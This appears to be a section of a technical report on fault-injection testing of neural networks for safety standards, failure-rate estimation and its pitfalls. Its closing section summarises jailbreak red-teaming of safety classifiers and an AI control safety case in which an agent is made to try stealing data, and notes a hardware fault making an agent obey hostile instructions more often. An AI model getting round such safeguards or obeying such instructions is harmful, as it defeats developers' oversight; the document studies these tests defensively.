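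ISO 26262 recommends fault injection at levels A and B and highly recommends it at C and D, according to a presentation at DVCon, a conference on chip verification. *RESCUE* (2019), an overview of a research project on chip reliability, describes fault injection as a check on the assumptions and estimates made earlier in the safety analysis, typically involving hundreds of thousands of simulations. According to a white paper from Siemens, which sells verification tools, testers also have to inject a second fault into the safety mechanism to see whether anything else catches the first. The standard normally requires testing no more than two faults at once.

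Engineers developed these methods for conventional electronics and software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) concluded that the standard's software fault-injection method also works for neural networks, for example by randomly altering trained weights. But the comparisons with lower-level tests showed that altering weights doesn't reproduce crashes or wrong addresses.

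ISO 26262 doesn't cover a network that misses a pedestrian on fault-free hardware. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, assign such perception failures to a separate standard, ISO 21448. A network can therefore be unsafe even if hardware faults very rarely cause it to fail.

Three newer documents deal with AI specifically. ISO/IEC (2024) TR 5469 describes risk factors and methods for three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function guarding AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements. The British Standards Institution still listed it as current in August 2026. Its successor, TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period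 closed in April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers random hardware errors in AI components, along with systematic errors and inadequate outputs, and gives guidance on building a safety argument.

In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The text on the European Commission's service desk lists redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. The article sets no failure rate, minimum coverage or test method, though the Commission must encourage the development of ways to measure robustness. An injection campaign could therefore support a claim of compliance, but no particular score would prove it.

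Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems put on the market before the date that applies to them have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

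The article won't apply directly to cars, because the Act's requirements apply to them through the rules on vehicle approval. The July regulation made a similar change for machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### From test results to a failure rate

The simplest calculation that connects an injection campaign to targets like those for ASILs is

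failure rate = fault rate × share of faults that are critical × (1 − coverage).

Suppose a car's vision processor has one fault per million hours, 1% of faults would be critical without the mitigation, and the mitigation neutralises 90% of those. The critical failure rate is then 10^−6 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 10^−9 per hour. These numbers are invented, but the fault rate is plausible, since ByteDance recorded silent corruption during training at a rate of about 5 × 10^−7 per GPU-hour.

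A sensitivity analysis of this claim gives the following results.

| Critical share | Coverage | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1 × 10^−9 |
| 3% | 90% | 3 × 10^−9 |
| 1% | 50% | 5 × 10^−9 |
| 3% | 50% | 1.5 × 10^−8 |

The last result is fifteen times the first and exceeds the ASIL D limit of 10^−8. An analyst who changed only one input at a time would have found a worst case of 5 × 10^−9 and concluded the design was safely within the limit. Tripling the critical share is realistic, because instruction-level injection caused up to three times as many critical errors as software injection in one of the image classifiers discussed earlier.

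Small errors in coverage matter more when coverage is high. Losing one percentage point raises the failure rate by 10% if coverage was 90%, doubles it if coverage was 99%, and makes it eleven times as high if coverage was 99.9%. A developer who claims very high coverage therefore has to measure it much more precisely.

The single-point fault metric can hide a weak mitigation. If the processor were the only hardware involved, the metric would be 99.9% in the first row and 98.5% in the last, just below the ASIL D target of 99%. But with a critical share of 1%, the metric would reach that target without any mitigation, because the network masks most faults by itself. A safety case should therefore report the mitigation's coverage separately.

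The formula leaves out crashes. Suppose 17% of faults stop the program, roughly the rate in the instruction-level tests of language models. At one fault per million hours, a backup system would be needed 1.7 × 10^−7 times an hour. If the backup fails once in 100 attempts, crashes add 1.7 × 10^−9 failures an hour, which is more than the silent failures in the first row.

It also leaves out the harm the mitigation does on healthy hardware. In the first row, the mitigation reduces dangerous failures from 10^−8 to 10^−9 an hour, so it prevents 9 × 10^−9 an hour. It is worth having only if it causes fewer than that on healthy hardware, which is fewer than one per 111 million hours. At 30 images a second, that is one failure per 12 trillion images, and no test set is nearly that large.

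This is a serious problem for mitigations that alter the network's values, such as range restriction. It is much less serious for mitigations that repeat a suspicious calculation, because repeating a correct calculation on healthy hardware gives the same answer. A false alarm then causes a delay, which can matter in a moving car, but doesn't change the output. When faults are rare, this is a good reason to prefer checksums with recomputation, even where range restriction neutralises more faults.

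### Five ways the calculation can go wrong

The most obvious problem is a fault that the tester didn't think of. Suppose one fault in 50 is of a kind missing from the fault model, half of these faults are critical, and the mitigation catches none of them. These faults alone would cause 10^−6 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 10^−8 failures an hour, ten times the original estimate. The campaign's confidence interval doesn't account for them, because it covers only the error from sampling the listed faults. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* that tests with several simultaneous faults may give results that are too optimistic or too pessimistic, because the number of possible combinations is practically infinite and nobody has a statistical basis for choosing which to test.

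The tester may also inject the right faults in the wrong proportions. Suppose a mitigation neutralises 99% of harmful errors in single values but only 40% of those in whole blocks of values. If a campaign has nine single-value errors for every block error, the measured coverage is 93.1%. If the two are equally common in the field, the real coverage is 69.5%, and more than four times as many harmful errors get through as the measured figure implies. Developers can guard against this by reporting coverage separately for each kind of fault, so that engineers can recalculate the average once field records are available.

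Results also vary by input. Ruospo and colleagues tested a small object detector on seven images, and one crowded picture of horses had the most unsafe results in every layer. An average over mostly simple images could therefore understate the risk in busy scenes, where a driving system has the most objects to track.

A further danger is that safeguards fail together. Two mitigations that each miss 10% of harmful faults will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same faults. Dependence can arise simply because some faults are harder to catch than others. Let m be the chance that a mitigation misses a particular fault, and assume it is the same for both mitigations. Then

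share missed by both = (average of m)² + variance of m.

If m is 0.1 for every fault, the variance is zero and both mitigations miss the same 1% of faults. If m is 0.5 for a fifth of the faults and zero for the rest, the average is still 0.1, but the share that both miss rises to 5%. A range limit and an alarm based on the same range are an extreme case, because both miss any wrong value that stays within the range.

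Using separate design teams doesn't guarantee that systems will fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

ISO 26262 calls for an analysis of dependent failures, which looks for shared causes such as a common clock or power supply. According to Bağbaba, this analysis is qualitative, so a numerical claim about two safeguards also needs a test of both together. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 harmful faults gets past both safeguards, a tester needs about 3,000 harmful faults, none of which gets past both. If 1% of injected faults are harmful, that takes about 300,000 injections.

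Developers can also tune a mitigation to the faults they test it on. Suppose a team tries 20 settings that all have a true coverage of 90%, and tests each on a different sample of 100 harmful faults. The best setting will score about 95% on average, by luck. Using that score in the calculation halves the estimated failure rate. The team should choose a setting with one sample of faults and measure its coverage with another. This removes the bias from picking the best score but leaves any error in the fault model, so it's better still if other people design the final test, preferably one that injects faults at a different level of the hardware.

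Finally, the system may change after the test. Ruospo and colleagues warn that even a small change, such as updated weights, can alter the result of a reliability assessment. Cars now receive software updates over the air. According to Andreasyan and colleagues, each update can require validating the system again, checking for new defects, requalifying the compiler and producing new evidence.

Repeating every test for every update would often be impractical, so a safety case could specify which changes require which tests. New weights might require another software fault-injection campaign and a check of the activation ranges, while a new GPU or compiler might require new instruction-level tests. The developer should set these rules before anyone is under pressure to release an update.

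### Why testing alone cannot prove very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 explain how little a long period without failures can establish. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who knows almost nothing about a system except that it has run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is then about

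t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours of operation without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. Under the zero-failure rule, claiming fewer than 10^−9 failures an hour at 95% confidence requires about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 cars driving day and night about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also explained that redundancy does not avoid the problem, because demonstrating that two versions fail independently at such low rates takes just as much testing.

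Fault injection partly avoids the problem because testers don't have to wait for a fault. In the original example, one injected fault in 1,000 causes a dangerous failure despite the mitigation, a rate that a few tens of thousands of injections can measure reasonably well. The remaining factor of 10^−6 an hour comes from records of how often hardware faults occur. Multiplying the two is a legitimate way to estimate the effect of known random faults, but it doesn't account for the chance that the safety argument is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an undiscovered design mistake makes the system fail at a rate of 10^−6 an hour. The expected failure rate is then about 1.1 × 10^−8 an hour, eleven times the calculated 10^−9, and more injections of the same kind will not reduce it.

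One reply is to include the doubt in the claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues described a conservative way to do this in 2011. If a developer is confident, except for a doubt of x, that the probability of failure is at most y, then the probability of failure is at most

x + y − xy.

The bound assumes that failure is certain whenever the developer is wrong. With 95% confidence that a mitigation misses at most 10% of harmful faults, the bound is 14.5%, which raises the failure rate in the example modestly, from 10^−9 to 1.45 × 10^−9. With 95% confidence that it misses at most 0.1%, the bound is about 5.1%, or 51 times the claimed 0.1%. A very strong claim about coverage is therefore of little use without equally strong confidence.

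A safety argument can also combine different kinds of evidence. A proof can cover every single-bit flip in a small monitor, a beam test can reveal faults that nobody listed, and field records can show how often each kind of fault occurs. This helps only if the sources don't share the same weakness. For example, two fault injection campaigns that use different software tools but the same single-flip fault model provide almost the same evidence.

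Fault injection is much better at disproving a claim than at proving one. If a developer claims that no single bit flip can make a braking system miss an obstacle, one reproducible counterexample refutes the claim, however rarely that bit flip would occur in practice. The developer can then fix the weakness or make a narrower claim. To find such counterexamples, searching for the most harmful faults is more useful than sampling faults at random.

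Comparing two designs is also easier than proving that either is safe enough. If both run on the same hardware and have the same fault rate, that rate cancels in the ratio of their failure rates. The comparison still has to use several fault models, because the ratio depends on the mix of faults and the ranking of mitigations has changed with the type of fault.

### Deliberate tests of safeguards in frontier AI

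Developers of the most capable AI models have published tests of their safeguards, but the best-known ones use attacks by people instead of hardware faults. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes filters meant to stop a language model from helping with subjects such as chemical weapons. People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the filters on nearly all forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a new version and tested it mainly with automatically generated attacks. Anthropic then invited the public to attack it, and one participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

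The two groups of attackers differed, so the result doesn't prove that the new version was weaker. But it shows why a safety case for a prototype's replacement needs more than the prototype's test results. The paper could serve as evidence in a safety case, but it isn't a complete safety case.

*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, includes a test of this kind in a full safety argument. An imaginary AI company uses a software agent internally and claims that the agent will not steal sensitive data. To test the safeguards, a team makes the agent try to steal data in an imitation of the company's systems. The argument depends on three assumptions: the team has made the agent as good at stealing as it could be, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the company estimates the real risk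 cautiously from the results.

These correspond closely to the assumptions behind an injection campaign, which are that the planted misbehaviour is at least as hard to stop as any real misbehaviour and that the test conditions match those in use. Neither document tests the safeguards under hardware faults. Adding such tests would be sensible, because a weight fault made one of the agents discussed earlier obey hostile instructions more often.
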